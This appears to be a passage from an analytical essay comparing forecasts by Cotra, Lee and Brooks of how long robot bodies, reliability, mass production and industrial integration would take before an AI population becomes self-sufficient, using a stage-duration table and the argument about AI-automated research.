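| Bodies good enough, including hands | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| Learning on the job and reliability | 2 | 15 | 19 |
| Numbers | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Integration into mines, power stations and factories | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| All five, one after another | 17 | 70 | |
| All five, with overlaps | 10 | 45 | |

The totals with overlaps assume that different teams can work on control and bodies at the same time, so only the slower of the two affects the total. Reliability work can't start until both are done, because engineers can't find out how a hand wears until they have the hand and a realistic way of using it. Mass production can start when reliability work is half finished, much as Waymo built up its fleet while people still helped the cars. Integration can start halfway through the expansion of production. The AI population isn't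 self-sufficient until every stage is complete.

In the fast case, control takes about as long as Levine expects. Good hands arrive in 2030, the earliest year Brooks allowed. Reliability takes two years, which is close to the minimum because running a hand for 20,000 hours takes more than two years. Building enough robots takes four years, which covers Epoch AI's three-year expansion and one more year to build up the fleet. Integration takes three years, slightly longer than the couple of years Cotra allows for adoption within the AI industry. Everything is finished in 2036, which matches Cotra's original forecast.

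The case for slow progress draws more on history. In *Four Time Scales*, Brooks argues that a new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He thinks software typically needs another 20 years or more to spread, and hardware even longer. For example, he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and driverless taxis are still a tiny share of traffic. He thinks technologies that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do it.

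The estimate of 20 years for bodies reflects his view that human-equivalent humanoids are decades away. The 15 years for reliability is slightly less than the 17 years Waymo has spent so far without eliminating its helpers. If a robot fleet grew at the Falcon 9's rate, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology, it would take about 14 years to go from one million robots to 100 million. Integration is harder to estimate, but with these overlaps it finishes 17.5 years after mass production starts, within Lee's range of 10 to 20. The total of 45 years gives a date of 2071, five years before Lee's median.

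The durations partly come from the people who made the two forecasts, so the closeness of these totals to the forecasts isn't evidence for either. The last column is more informative. If just one stage is slow, the total rises from 10 years to between 16 and 26, so Cotra's forecast depends on every stage going well. That would be very unlikely if the stages were independent, but they aren't, because an AI much better than people at research might speed up all of them.

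Reliability might also be less of an obstacle for some machines than for others. In late 2025 a factory in Oregon shut down a Sawyer robot, made by one of Brooks's former companies, after 35,236 hours of operation, about as many as a person works in 20 years of manual labour. Sawyer has one arm and stays in one place, so it avoids the falls and overheated forearms that trouble humanoids. An AI population that used mostly machines like this could get through the reliability stage faster, but integration might take longer because each workplace would have to suit the machines.

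Cotra's median of mid-2032 for parity in AI production is hard to reconcile with this table. It leaves less than six years to get there, although parity doesn't require machines to do every task. Even at the top of Epoch AI's plausible range, factories would have made only about 7.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. AI would therefore have to speed up building factories and power stations as well as research, or do much of the work with specialised machines.

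### What separates Cotra from Lee

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on whether AI could become intelligent enough. In their conversation, Cotra recalls that Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expects it to lack the robot bodies it would need.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how long production takes, but this explains less than half of the gap. Lee's median is 50 years, and he allows 10 to 20 of those for production, which leaves roughly 30 to 40 years until a good enough prototype. If Cotra persuaded him that the prototype was only five years away and he kept his production estimate, his total would fall to 15 to 25 years, or 2041 to 2051. If he instead kept his prototype estimate and shortened production to four years, his total would be 34 to 44 years.

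The table gives a similar result. The total is 35 years if the first three stages are slow and the last two are fast, but 22.5 years if the first three are fast and the last two are slow. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how soon anyone will have a robot worth making in large numbers.

Cotra expects AI to shorten that wait by automating AI research and producing systems that learn physical skills from far less data. She says she and Lee also disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology. Lee thinks it might take decades.

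A reader asked Brooks whether development was getting faster, so that something like the car might now take 10 years to become common instead of 50. Brooks replied that people always believe their own time is different, and that there is no reason to think so now. That is a good answer to someone who is merely impressed by recent progress, but a weaker one to Cotra, who gives a specific reason to expect faster development. In all of Brooks's examples, people did the research. If AI takes over most of it, the usual 10 to 20 years from idea to demonstration could shrink, because researchers spend much of that time thinking, failing and waiting for the next good idea.

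The historical record would still be relevant to the work that doesn't depend on thinking. An AI couldn't speed up a test of how long a robot hand lasts under normal use, and it would have to wait for concrete to set and for new factories to open. These delays fall mostly in the stages after the prototype, and Lee's 10 to 20 years for those stages has more support than his 30 to 40 years for the prototype. An early prototype followed by slow production would put self-sufficient AI in the 2040s. Neither of them forecasts that, but it combines the better-supported half of each argument, provided that AI comes to do most AI research within the next few years. If it doesn't, the record of robot forecasts supports Lee's forecast.
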